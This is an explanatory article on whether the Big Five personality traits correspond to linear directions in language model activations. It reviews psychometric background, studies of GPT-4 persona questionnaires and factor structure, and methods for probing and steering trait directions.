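# Big Five personality traits as linear directions in language models, and their effect on other behaviours

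## What are the Big Five, and what would it mean for a model to contain them as directions?

The Big Five are broad traits that psychologists use to describe how people differ in personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The initials give the set its other name, OCEAN. Each trait is a scale, and most people are near the middle. Openness runs from shallowness to imagination and curiosity, conscientiousness from carelessness to organisation and reliability, extraversion from silence and reserve to talkativeness and assertiveness, and agreeableness from hostility and distrust to kindness and warmth. Neuroticism covers nervousness and moodiness, and some questionnaires score it in reverse as emotional stability.

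Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write like a shy person or a boisterous one. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers that researchers can read and change. Several research groups have asked whether each of the Big Five personality traits corresponds to a direction in those numbers, and how shifting the numbers along that direction affects the model's behaviour.

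### Trait words and ratings

The Big Five came from analyses of the everyday words people use to describe themselves and others, not from a theory of the mind (John et al., 2008). These analyses rest on the lexical hypothesis, which holds that the differences that matter most in people's dealings with one another will end up as single words in the language. *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits* (Goldberg, 1993) traces this idea to Francis Galton. If it is right, a dictionary is a sensible place to look for personality traits. Galton consulted one in 1884, and Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert searched Webster's in 1936. In the 1940s Raymond Cattell took about 4,500 trait terms from their list and reduced them to 35 variables, each a group of related adjectives and phrases.

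Researchers then asked people to rate someone they knew, and looked at which ratings rose and fell together. *Big-Five Model* (2023) gives an example from Cattell's data, in which acquaintances who found a person "talkative" also tended to find them "enthusiastic". A correlation coefficient measures such a link on a scale from −1 (one rating always falls as the other rises) to 1 (they always rise together). Cattell, who calculated his correlations without a computer, believed that at least a dozen separate factors lay behind them, but others who reanalysed his variables kept finding five.

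John Digman's change of mind illustrates why researchers settled on five factors. In 1977 he still held that there were at least ten. The next year he rechecked the correlation tables from several classic studies and found clerical errors in two of Cattell's. He also found that the factors matched across studies when he extracted five, but not when he extracted six or more. Goldberg changed his mind too. He had preferred a three-factor scheme until a decade of his own analyses of large adjective lists, published in 1990, kept turning up five. In 1992 he published a standard set of marker words for identifying the factors: 100 adjectives, 20 per factor, which people rate from 1 to 9, according to UBC Sauder's *Trait Descriptive Adjectives (TDA)*.

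Goldberg and Dean Peabody compared ratings of people with judgements about how similar trait words are in meaning. The two kinds of data gave quite similar structures, with five dimensions from the ratings and six from the judgements. So a language model that had learned only which trait words are similar in meaning would probably contain much of the Big Five pattern, whether or not it had anything like a personality of its own.

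### From answers to a score

Many questionnaires use short statements instead of single adjectives. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of such statements, includes a 50-item version of Goldberg's markers with ten statements per trait. People rate how accurately each statement describes them, from 1 ("Very Inaccurate") to 5 ("Very Accurate").

IPIP's scoring rule adds the answer to "Am the life of the party" directly to the extraversion score. Agreeing with "Don't talk a lot" indicates lower extraversion, so the rule first subtracts that answer from 6, which turns a 1 into a 5 and a 2 into a 4. Someone who answers 4 to the first statement and 2 to the second therefore gets 4 + (6 − 2) = 8 points out of a possible 10. Adding up the points for all ten statements gives an extraversion score between 10 and 50.

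Reverse-keyed statements also reduce the effect of careless agreement. A person who marks 5 for everything gets five 5s and five 1s on extraversion, for a total of 30, the midpoint. Reverse-keying helps less on emotional stability, where only two of the ten statements are positively keyed, so the same person scores 18 and appears rather neurotic.

### Factor loadings

A score of this kind takes for granted that the ten statements belong together. Factor analysis is the method for checking. It starts from the correlations among all the answers and looks for a small number of unobserved variables, the factors, that could account for them. Each observed score becomes a weighted sum of the factors plus a remainder:

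score = (loading on E × E) + (loading on A × A) + … + remainder

Here E and A are a person's standing on extraversion and agreeableness, and the loadings are the weights. A loading near zero means the factor adds almost no information about that score.

Kajonius and Johnson (2019), in *Assessing the Structure of the Five Factor Model of Personality*, ran such an analysis on answers from 320,128 people in the United States who had filled in a 120-item questionnaire online. They grouped the items into 30 narrower scales called facets, with four items each. Four of those facets show the pattern well:

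| Facet | Sample statement | Loading on extraversion | Loading on agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendliness | Make friends easily | .85 | .11 |
| Gregariousness | Love large parties | .83 | −.08 |
| Cooperation | Love a good fight (reverse-keyed) | −.05 | .72 |
| Altruism | Love to help others | .31 | .57 |

The loadings predict that a person one standard deviation above average in extraversion, and average on the other factors, will score about 0.83 standard deviations above average in gregariousness and almost exactly average in cooperation. Altruism loads mainly on agreeableness but also somewhat on extraversion. Other facets matched their assigned factors less closely. Assertiveness, for example, is officially part of extraversion but loaded .25 on it and .53 on conscientiousness. Together the five factors accounted for 51% of the variance in the facet scores, leaving about half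 of the differences between people on these facets unexplained.

The correlations also don't determine where the axes should go. Goldberg compares this to early mapmakers' choice of north-south and east-west, when any other set of perpendicular axes would have covered the globe equally well. Psychologists still disagree about some of the placement. The questionnaire tradition of Paul Costa and Robert McCrae puts warmth under extraversion, while the tradition based on trait words puts it under agreeableness. There is better evidence for the five-dimensional space than for any particular set of five axes in it. A researcher looking for the extraversion direction in a language model is therefore looking for an axis that psychologists placed partly by convention. Rival schemes, such as the six-trait HEXACO, place the axes elsewhere.

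The traits are also not independent of one another in people. In a sample of 884 adults, *Resting-State Functional Brain Connectivity Best Predicts the Personality Dimension of Openness* reports that neuroticism correlated negatively with conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, while those three correlated positively with one another. Digman (1997) explains that trait scores can correlate even when an analyst defines the factors as uncorrelated, because the statements that make up each score form clusters that do not lie exactly on the factor axes. For example, altruism counts towards agreeableness but also brings a little extraversion into that score.

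The correlations between the five traits are large enough to matter. Dunkel, van der Linden and colleagues (2021), in *The General Factor of Personality as Ego-Resiliency*, took trait correlations pooled from 212 published tables, added a measure of resilience, and tested several models. A model with five independent factors scored 0.54 on an index of fit where values above roughly 0.9 count as acceptable. A model with higher-order factors above the five scored 0.97. Dunkel and colleagues interpret the shared pattern as a real general factor of personality, but it may instead arise because some people endorse every desirable description of themselves. Either way, five unrelated traits in a language model would differ from the pattern found in people.

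### Activations and directions

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it has a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. The activations that matter most here belong to the residual stream, a running state that each layer updates by computing an adjustment from the current list and adding it to that list. In a large model the list has thousands of entries, but the geometry is the same with two.

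With two entries, an activation h is a point on a sheet of paper and a direction v is an arrow. To find out how far h lies along v, multiply the matching entries and add the results. This is the dot product, and when v has length 1 it gives the projection of h onto v. Suppose that v = (0.6, 0.8) were an extraversion direction. Its length is 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. For an activation h = (2, 1) the projection is

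0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0

and for another activation, (−1, 0.5), it is −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2. If v really tracks extraversion, the first text is the more extraverted of the two. Researchers estimate v from texts whose trait level they already know.

Steering uses the same arrow to change the activation. While the model runs, the researcher replaces h with h + αv, where α, the steering coefficient, sets the strength of the push. With α = 3:

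(2, 1) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 3.4)

The projection of the new point onto v is 2.28 + 2.72 = 5.0, exactly 3 more than before. The component at right angles to v doesn't change. Along (−0.8, 0.6), it is −1 for both the old point and the new one. A negative α moves the point the other way, towards introversion. The later layers then process the altered numbers as if the model had produced them itself.

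The right value of α depends on the length of v and on how large the activations are at that layer. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found that Meta's Llama 3.3 70B produced gibberish when α went above 0.4 or below −0.4. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, warn that when v has length 1, the best α may be 10,000. These figures don't conflict, because they use different units. Blas and colleagues avoid the problem by scaling v to the data, so that α = 1 equals half the distance between the high-trait and low-trait averages.

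All of this rests on the linear representation hypothesis. As Blas and colleagues state it, models represent concepts as directions in activation space, and moving along such a direction makes the model more likely to express the concept. The hypothesis can hold for some concepts and not others, and Frising and Balcells point to growing evidence that models do not encode everything linearly. For a trait, the strong version would mean that a single direction works in every context, and that equal steps along it produce roughly equal changes whether the starting point is shy or sociable. It would fail if, for example, extraversion at a party and extraversion in a job interview had quite different directions.

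### Reading, steering and independence

Someone who says that a model "contains" the Big Five as directions could mean any of three things:

- The trait can be read. Projecting an activation onto the direction tells you how strongly the text, or the character the model is playing, shows the trait.
- The trait can be steered. Adding the direction to the activations changes what the model does, in the way the trait's name would lead you to expect.
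- The traits can be adjusted independently. Pushing along the extraversion direction changes extraversion and leaves the other four where they were.

Success at reading does not guarantee success at the other two, as the two-number example shows. Suppose later layers use only the first number to produce words, and the second is a by-product that rises and falls with the first in every text the researcher collected. The direction (0, 1) would then predict the trait perfectly, but adding any amount of it would change nothing, because nothing downstream depends on the second number.

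A probe (a simple model trained to read a trait from activations) can succeed for the wrong reason. In one set-up, Blas and colleagues asked models whether a statement described them, filled in "Yes" or "No" as the answer, and trained probes on the resulting activations. The probes told each trait from its opposite with no test errors at every layer of 14 models. Blas and colleagues attribute this to the words "Yes" and "No", and a direction that mostly tracks agreement may not make a model more sociable. Frising and Balcells found more direct evidence that a direction can be better for reading a trait than for steering it. Their directions cleanly separated adjectives from the two ends of each trait. The same directions steered the model reliably when it had to pick from a list of statements, but had limited influence on its free writing.

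Steering can also change another trait along with the intended one. In the earlier example with v = (0.6, 0.8), the push that raised extraversion from 2 to 5 moved the first number from 2 to 3.8. If agreeableness has the direction (1, 0), the same push raised it by 1.8. Choosing directions at right angles to each other removes this overlap, but it does not guarantee separate effects on behaviour, because later layers may combine the two directions, and a more talkative reply may simply read as warmer.

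It is also hard to say how independent the five directions should be. An engineer who wants five separate controls would count it as a fault if changing another trait also shifted agreeableness. But the traits are correlated in people, so a psychologist would expect some shift and might ask whether it follows the human pattern. In people, conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism tend to go together (psychologists call this group stability), as do extraversion and openness (plasticity). Blas and colleagues got smooth, nearly linear control over individual traits with their best directions, but the other traits also shifted, and those shifts did not match the two human groups.

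## Does GPT-4 show a cleaner Big Five structure than people do?

Researchers can run a factor analysis on a language model's questionnaire answers, just as psychologists do with people's. Much of this work used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and has since replaced with newer models. OpenAI has not released GPT-4's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, so outside researchers could not record its activations and these studies examined only its answers.

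Two research groups found a very clean five-factor pattern in those answers, and one of them found it cleaner than in the people GPT-4 was imitating. Three other groups found a poor match with human data or no sensible pattern. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in how the groups got a single model to answer like many different people.

### GPT-4 in the role of other people

Factor analysis needs respondents who answer differently, because identical sets of answers contain no correlations. A model that gets the same prompt each time tends to answer similarly. Researchers therefore usually have it play a series of characters, called personas, and treat each one as a respondent.

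Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, had GPT-4 play real people with known Big Five profiles and compared its questionnaire answers with the people's own. GPT-4's answers had higher internal consistency, meaning that answers to different items for the same trait agreed more closely. Its factors were also more distinct, and its trait scores closely tracked those of the people it played. A second simulation gave the same results, but the role-play became less robust as the roles became more complex. Adding demographic details changed how well some trait scores matched the originals, although it helped the scores predict other outcomes.

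The close match with the originals is less impressive than it sounds. If a model starts from a person's trait levels, it can reproduce those scores in its questionnaire answers as long as it has a good knowledge of which statements go with which traits, without being able to infer someone's personality from other facts about them.

In *The use of ChatGPT for personality research* (de Winter, Driessen and Dodou, 2024), GPT-4 invented 2,000 characters, each with an age, a gender, a job and three short phrases of description. One is a 24-year-old graphic designer who always has a sketchbook with her. A later version of GPT-4 then rated each character on the BFI-10, a ten-item questionnaire with two statements per trait. The researchers repeated every rating ten times, with the statements in a different random order each time, and averaged the results.

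They analysed the averages with principal component analysis, which, like factor analysis, groups items by how they vary together. Ignoring signs, every item loaded between 0.84 and 0.97 on the component for its own trait and at most 0.21 on any other. Most of the descriptions did not use Big Five vocabulary ("extroverted" appeared in 8 of the 2,000), so GPT-4 usually had to infer the traits.

Still, this was an easy test, because the two statements for each trait are close to opposites. The extraversion items are "is reserved" and "is outgoing, sociable", and the conscientiousness items are "tends to be lazy" and "does a thorough job". Anyone who understands the words will give opposite answers to the two statements, and five pairs of opposites produce five clean components. Averaging over ten runs also removed much of the random variation. Researchers can't do this with people, who get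 bored or remember their earlier answers.

The relations between the traits came out much less well. De Winter and colleagues compared them with published human results:

| Pair of traits | GPT-4's personas | Human studies |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion and conscientiousness | −.26 | .21 |
| Neuroticism and openness | .29 | −.12 |
| Neuroticism and agreeableness | −.44 | −.26 |
| Neuroticism and extraversion | −.09 | −.26 |
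| Neuroticism and conscientiousness | −.24 | −.32 |

Two of the five correlations have the wrong sign. GPT-4 grouped the items as the questionnaire's designers intended, but the traits correlated differently across its characters than they do across real people. Its sociable characters, for example, tended to be a little less conscientious.

The choice of characters also affected how clean the structure looked. The average loading of an item on its own component was 0.92 in the original set and about 0.90 in two sets of personas that GPT-4 wrote to be realistic. It rose to 0.94 when de Winter and colleagues asked for descriptions in Big Five terminology, and was highest, at 0.95, in the least lifelike set, which used film characters such as Indiana Jones.

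### How removing noise raises Cronbach's alpha

The usual measure of internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale with k items,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Alpha is high when people who score high on one item also score high on the others. Suppose four people rate three extraversion statements from 1 to 5:

| Person | Life of the party | Starts conversations | Enjoys attention | Total |
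|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Cara | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Dev | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 |

The item variances are 2, 1 and 2, which add up to 5, and the variance of the totals is 9. Alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 5/9) = 0.67.

Suppose a model plays the same four people but is given only each person's overall level of extraversion. It answers 2, 2, 2 for Ann and Ben, and 4, 4, 4 for Cara and Dev. Each item now has a variance of 1 and the totals are the same as before, so alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 3/9) = 1.

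Alpha has gone from mediocre to perfect, although the model's answers don't measure anyone's extraversion more accurately. They no longer distinguish Ann, who avoids parties but doesn't mind attention, from Ben, who likes parties but dislikes attention. Some item-specific variation is error that a psychologist would want to remove, such as the effect of a misread question, but some reflects real differences between people. People are often mixed cases like Ann and Ben, so a sample without any represents a population poorly.

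Stating trait levels in the prompt pushes a model's answers towards a cleaner Big Five structure. If the prompt describes a character as highly conscientious, GPT-4 can answer every conscientiousness item from that description. Its answers to those items are then consistent with one another, and the factor analysis recovers the traits the researcher put into the prompt. If the researcher also chose the five trait levels independently, the factors will tend to be independent too, whatever the model has learned about how traits correlate in people.

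Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026), in *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, similarly describe the GPT-4 factors found by Wang, Zhao and colleagues as unrealistically pure, with few of the usual links between traits.

GPT-4's answers might instead give a purer picture than human data of how the traits are related. De Winter and colleagues point out that some of the correlation between traits in human data may come from people's habit of describing themselves favourably. Correlations also change when people rate someone else instead of themselves. This could explain why some of GPT-4's correlations are weaker, but it doesn't easily explain the rest of the table. Extraversion and conscientiousness are negatively correlated in GPT-4's answers and positively correlated in people's, and a general habit of giving flattering answers would not obviously reverse that correlation without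 causing similar distortions elsewhere. GPT-4's link between neuroticism and agreeableness is also stronger than the human one.

Checking only the factor structure can also miss serious errors. In all but one of the studies in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025), simulated answers reproduced the expected factor structure. But they did not match human samples on the correlations between pairs of variables, the distribution of answers or the amount of variation.

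### Studies in which the structure broke down

The Cambridge psychologists Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer the Big Five Inventory and eight other measures as two kinds of persona, with every item in a separate request. The 150 "generic" personas each consisted of four or five random sentences from a dataset of short character descriptions made for chatbots. The other 1,000 each described a real respondent to a BBC personality survey, mostly by demographic facts such as age, occupation, income and number of children.

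With the generic personas, GPT-4's alphas reached the conventional threshold of 0.70 on all 13 subscales. With the demographic personas, only 4 of the 13 did, and 3 fell between 0.10 and 0.50. A person's age and income evidently weren't enough to make GPT-4's answers consistent. Petrov and colleagues note that the links between demographics and personality are weak in people too.

They then ran a confirmatory factor analysis. In an exploratory analysis, the computer looks for whatever grouping best describes the data. In a confirmatory one, the researcher says beforehand which items belong to which factor, and the computer measures how well that model reproduces the observed correlations. The usual version allows no cross-loadings, so every item has to belong to exactly one trait. Human answers often do badly on this test, and they did here:

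| Answers from | GFI (higher is better) | IFI (higher is better) | RMSEA (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the BBC survey | .81 | .75 | .06 |
| GPT-4, generic personas | .52 | .64 | .11 |
| GPT-3.5, generic personas | .62 | .65 | .09 |
| GPT-3.5, demographic personas | .80 | .57 | .06 |

In Petrov and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's traits were less distinct than people's. With generic personas, the correlations between its traits were well above the human level. Most of its loadings were comparable to the human ones, but all but one of the neuroticism loadings were below 0.40. With demographic personas, the analysis failed for GPT-4, and Petrov and colleagues think this was because the estimated traits overlapped too much for the computer to separate them.

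GPT-3.5 with demographic personas almost equals the human data on two of the three fit indices, even though most of its loadings were below 0.50. When items hardly correlate, a factor model has little to explain and can easily appear to fit. The sample of 150 personas is also small for a questionnaire of this length, and small samples tend to lower the GFI. Petrov and colleagues took the first digit anywhere in GPT-4's reply as its answer, so a reply that began "On a scale of 1 to 5" would have counted as a 1. The results for the demographic personas are still poor, since their items did not even agree with one another, but these problems make the size of the gap between GPT-4's generic personas and people uncertain.

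In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave the HEXACO-60, a 60-item questionnaire that measures six personality traits, to two versions of GPT-4 and one of GPT-3.5, about 400 times each. They used no personas and varied only the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. They also gave the questionnaire to a representative British sample, which had 365 people after exclusions.

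The newer GPT-4 version answered some items identically every time, which ruled out factor analysis. For the older version, the confirmatory analysis did not converge, and an exploratory analysis found seven factors, most of them arbitrary. The first consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items from different traits, so it seems to reflect the items' wording and scoring more than their content. The human data fitted the six-trait model only moderately well, but an exploratory analysis still grouped most of the items sensibly.

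Peereboom and colleagues also show that ordinary trait scores would have hidden the problem. People who score higher on honesty and humility tend to score lower on "dark" traits such as entitlement and cruelty. The older GPT-4's average scores had the same negative correlations, though most were weaker. Someone looking only at those averages could have concluded that the questionnaires worked for GPT-4, even though items meant to measure the same trait didn't correlate as they should.

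Carpi and De Vincenzo compared GPT-4 Turbo with 111 Italian university students on a ten-item Big Five questionnaire that GPT had helped to create. They generated 150 sets of answers by asking the model to respond as an Italian student, and another 150 by adding details such as age, field of study and housing. The plain prompt produced very uniform answers. Adding details made the answers more varied, but still less varied than the students'. Both simulated groups scored higher than the students on agreeableness, extraversion and openness, and lower on conscientiousness.

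Carpi and De Vincenzo compared the model's ten correlations between pairs of traits with the students', but did not test the factor structure. The similarity was 0.37 for the plain prompt and 0.08 for the detailed personas, where 1 would be a perfect match. Both figures are rough, because they rest on only ten correlations and the human data came from a small student sample. The reversed signs in the persona group are clearer evidence of a problem, because de Winter and colleagues found the same thing in a much larger set of characters.

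### Why the results differ

The studies varied different things to produce their "respondents", and most of the pattern follows from that:

| Study | What varied between sets of answers | Questionnaire | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zhao and colleagues | Big Five profiles of real people | Big Five scales | Cleaner factors than in the people |
| de Winter and colleagues | Characters written by GPT-4 | BFI-10 | Five clean components |
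| Petrov and colleagues | Random descriptive sentences | Big Five Inventory | Consistent items, but a worse fit than human data |
| Petrov and colleagues | Mostly demographics | Big Five Inventory | Low consistency, no usable solution |
| Peereboom and colleagues | Temperature | HEXACO-60 | Mostly arbitrary factors |
| Carpi and De Vincenzo | Repeated requests, or student demographics | Ten GPT-written items | Trait correlations unlike the students' |

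Differences between respondents come from the people themselves in human data, but from the prompts and chance in these experiments. The more a prompt says about a character's personality, the more neatly the answers group by trait. Without a persona, the answers vary only at random, and there is no reason for random variation to fall into five or six human traits, even if the model can correctly describe extraversion.

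The null result from Peereboom and colleagues is therefore good evidence that GPT-4, by default, does not behave like a population of people with different HEXACO personalities. It is only weak evidence about whether the model has learned how traits work. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy with a population may be wrong. If a model is more like one individual, analysing differences between its repeated answers can't recover a trait structure, just as you couldn't find the Big Five by testing one person 400 times.

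Other studies support this explanation. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found too little variation for factor analysis in one of its set-ups, even at higher temperatures. When it used one-line personas such as "I love to hike", which contain little information about personality, the five dimensions did not appear as they do in people. The HEXACO scheme itself probably did not cause the failure in *Cognitive Phantoms*. *Applying psychometrics to large language model simulated populations* gave the HEXACO questionnaire to a simulated population and compared the scores with factors from the agents' ratings on trait words. The absolute correlation between the two measures was 0.93 for conscientiousness, but only 0.45 for openness.

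The choice of questionnaire and statistical test accounts for some of the remaining differences. Ten items in opposite pairs make a simple structure easy to find, while a longer questionnaire has more items that could plausibly belong to two traits. An exploratory analysis allows an item to relate to both traits, but the confirmatory model doesn't. The wording of the task may also matter, since De Winter and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate a described person, much as an observer would, whereas Petrov and colleagues asked it to adopt the persona.

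Stating traits outright in a prompt can even worsen the result of a confirmatory test. *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compared three sources of personas on seven models, including GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4. The sources were a dataset of everyday character descriptions, a set of trait adjectives, and 357 interviews with real people who answered 32 questions about their lives. The human benchmark was 1,559 people who had filled in the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire.

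The adjective prompts gave the worst fit to the Big Five model. Each prompt set the level of only one trait, and with GPT-4o the resulting characters were spread out towards the extremes. The everyday descriptions bunched them in the middle. GPT-4o came closest to the human distribution when given an interview. So stating a trait can make answers to that trait's items agree without producing a realistic population, and richer information about real people reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Across models, the average correlation between interview-based scores and people's own scores was between 0.43 and 0.52.

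The correlations between traits depend on the personas even more than the item groupings do. Versions of GPT-4 gave correlations that were too high when they were given random descriptions, and some with reversed signs when they were given invented characters. In *Do LLM Personas Dream of Bull Markets?* (2024), nine of the ten correlations between GPT-4's traits were no larger than 0.16, while the scores on every trait were more spread out than in people. These studies can't establish a single set of trait correlations for GPT-4, because each result reflects both what the model has learned and the set of personas the researchers created.

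### Do newer models do the same?

Models newer than GPT-4 also make people too coherent. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and models from four Chinese developers. Their human data came from 816 Chinese participants. They gave each model a participant's answers to 20 Big Five items and asked it to predict the same person's answers on nine other scales, which measured things like stress, resilience and self-compassion.

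Liu and colleagues then compared the correlations between scales in the models' predictions with those in the human data. The models largely reproduced the pattern but exaggerated it. For Gemini, each increase of 0.10 in a human correlation went with an increase of about 0.14 in the predicted one (a slope of 1.42), and every model had a slope above 1. Liu and colleagues propose that models act as idealised participants whose answers lack the random error in human self-reports.

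Classical test theory, the standard statistical account of measurement error, shows that this could be enough:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scale 1 × reliability of scale 2)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that isn't due to random error, and alpha is one estimate of it. If both scales had a reliability of 0.70, the observed correlation would be 0.70 times the true one. A respondent without random error would then show correlations 1/0.70 = 1.43 times as large as the human ones, which is almost exactly Gemini's slope.

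But the same result could also arise because the model was given only 20 answers, so its predictions for stress and resilience both came from the same information. In people, stress also depends on illness, money and many other things that a Big Five questionnaire doesn't record. Leaving those out makes the predicted scales agree too closely, even if the human answers contained no error. Liu and colleagues also found that models which exaggerated more were better at predicting individuals. This fits their account, but it would also happen if some models made better use of the 20 answers.

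Wang, Zou and colleagues saw a similar exaggeration when they simulated helpful and harmful behaviour at work. The links between personality and behaviour mostly ran in the same direction as in people, but were often too strong. The researchers suggest that models rely on typical or idealised associations from their training data. If so, some of the extra coherence comes from stereotypes rather than cleaner measurement.

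Newer models' answers still vary very little when the models aren't given personas. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports results from 20 runs of the Big Five Inventory on each of three OpenAI models. GPT-5's scores had a standard deviation of 0.16 for conscientiousness and 0.21 for neuroticism, compared with 0.73 and 0.88 among people. Such low variation would cause the same problem for a factor analysis as it does with GPT-4's answers.

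### From answers to internal structure

Even if every study had found five perfect factors in GPT-4's answers, that would not show that the model stores a quantity for each trait and looks it up as it answers. A much simpler procedure could give the same result. For each item, the model might compare the statement with the persona and choose a high number if their meanings agree and a low one if they conflict. A persona described as outgoing would then get a 5 for "is talkative" and a 1 for "tends to be quiet". Over many personas, scores on the sociability items would vary together, and a factor analysis would report a clean extraversion factor even though nothing in the procedure represents extraversion as such.

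Liu and colleagues have some evidence against the simplest version of this idea. The language models reproduced the human correlations much better than a baseline built from a separate model that scores how closely two texts are related. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they usually condensed the 20 answers into a short personality summary and then answered from that. Giving a model only the summary worked about as well as giving it the original answers.

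The reasoning may also help explain why the simulated answers are so consistent. The models identified the right traits for each prediction but did not distinguish between more and less informative items within a trait. For example, they treated a person's separate answers about conscientiousness as roughly interchangeable, much like the imaginary model that gave Ann and Ben identical answers.

A written summary is still part of the model's output, and researchers disagree about whether such reasoning accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Even if it does, a sentence like "this person is anxious but organised" doesn't show whether anxiety has a single direction in the activations, several directions for different situations, or none. De Winter and colleagues note that their results don't make the Big Five the only or the dominant structure inside GPT-4, and that other personality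 tests might have produced their own factors just as easily.

The HEXACO-60's failure to produce sensible factors at varying temperatures doesn't rule out trait directions in GPT-4. The model's activations could barely move along a trait direction while it gives its default answers, but move much further when it plays a shy or quarrelsome character.

Researchers can check this directly in models with public weights, although a questionnaire study of such a model may still examine only its answers. In *Psychological Investigation of Personality Knowledge in a Large Language Model*, Zhao, Iwai and colleagues used Mistral 7B, a small open model. They gave it one trait statement at a time as its personality, such as "Making friends easily", and asked it to rate itself on the 60 items of the BFI-2. They did this for 120 statements and ran an exploratory factor analysis on the resulting 120 rows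 of ratings.

Five factors partly matched the Big Five. Eight of the twelve conscientiousness items loaded on one factor, but "Leaves a mess, doesn't clean up" also loaded with the agreeableness items. Because each row began with a statement about a trait, the analysis mainly shows which trait statements Mistral treats as implying one another. Goldberg and Peabody found a similar structure decades earlier in judgements of word meaning, which are close to what this analysis measures. Zhao and colleagues analysed only Mistral's ratings, though they could also have recorded the activations behind them.

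## Can the five traits be read from a model's activations?

Researchers who have a model's weights can study its activations as well as its questionnaire answers. They can have it play a shy character and then a sociable one, record the activations each time, and look for a direction along which the two sets differ. Several groups have found such directions, either for the Big Five or for much longer lists of traits. It is harder to establish what a direction tracks, because text from sociable characters also differs from text from shy ones in vocabulary, mood and subject, and a probe can pick up any of these differences.

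### Three ways to find a direction

Linear regression needs a trait score for every activation. It finds the weights w and constant b that minimise the sum of the squared differences between w · a + b and the score of each activation a. The weights w are the trait direction.

The mean-difference method computes a trait's direction by taking the average activation for high-trait text and subtracting the average activation for low-trait text.

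Singular-value decomposition (SVD) uses no trait information. Applied to activations with their overall average subtracted, it gives the direction along which they vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on.

The three methods can give different answers for the same data. Suppose a model had only two numbers per text. The first is 1 if the writer enjoys company and −1 if not, and the second is 1 if the text is full of exclamation marks and −1 if not. Let the extraversion score simply equal the first number. A researcher collects 20 texts:

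| Number of texts | Enjoys company | Exclamation marks | Extraversion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Both numbers have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8.

Regression gives the direction (1, 0), because the first number predicts the score perfectly and the second adds nothing. The general formula is w = Σ⁻¹c, where Σ holds the variances and covariances of the features and c holds each feature's covariance with the score. Here c = (1, 0.8), and

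w = (1 / 0.36) × (1 − 0.8 × 0.8, 0.8 − 0.8) = (1, 0)

The ten high-scoring texts average (1, 0.8) and the ten low-scoring ones average (−1, −0.8), so the mean difference is (2, 1.6), which points along c = (1, 0.8). This direction includes the exclamation marks because it lacks the correction for overlap that Σ⁻¹ makes. Projecting onto c still puts all 20 texts on the correct side of zero, but the unusual ones are close to it. A typical extravert's text projects to 1.8, while the text by the extravert with a flat writing style projects to 0.2.

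SVD gives (1, 1) as the main direction, which accounts for 90% of the variance. This looks like a decent extraversion direction only because these texts differ in little else. If the model had a third number for the text's topic, with a variance of 10 and no relation to personality, SVD would give (0, 0, 1) instead.

Regression can also mislead, because it can give weight to a number that doesn't change with extraversion. Suppose the first number is extraversion plus something unrelated, such as the length of the reply, and the second number is that length alone. Regression gives (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first leaves extraversion. The mean difference is (1, 0), because the average length is the same at high and low extraversion. The regression direction is better for reading the trait, but the mean difference shows how the activations change when the trait does,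 together with anything that happens to change alongside it.

### An early map of 179 traits

In *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering*, Allbert, Wiles and Grankovsky (2024) used a version of the mean difference on Meta's Llama 3 8B. They listed 179 traits, from "introverted" and "organized" to "sadistic", and chose an uncensored copy of the model so that it would play the unpleasant ones. For each trait they wrote a prompt of a few sentences. For introversion, they told the model to be reserved and to mention how much it enjoys time alone. They ran 1,500 prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions for chatbots, with and without the trait prompt. They computed the trait's vector at layer 18, where they had seen the largest effect on the model's style, by subtracting the average activation without the trait prompt from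 the average with it.

Traits with similar meanings got similar vectors. A clustering algorithm with 20 groups put "introverted" with "solitary", "reserved" and "loner", and "extroverted" with "outgoing" and "sociable" (though also with "homebody"). Allbert and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis on the vectors and listed the traits closest to and furthest from each component:

| Component | Traits at one end | Traits at the other end |
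|---|---|---|
| 1 | neglectful, uninterested, apathetic | strategic thinker, planner, trustworthy |
| 2 | amiable, outgoing, sociable | unsympathetic, rigid thinker, loner |
| 3 | passive, timid, shy | vengeful, competitive, bold |
| 4 | fragile, sensitive, emotional | spontaneous, unsystematic, practical thinker |

The first component looks rather like conscientiousness in reverse, and the second mixes extraversion with agreeableness. The resemblance is loose because the traits on the list determine which components can appear, and this list has more than a dozen words for cruelty and depravity.

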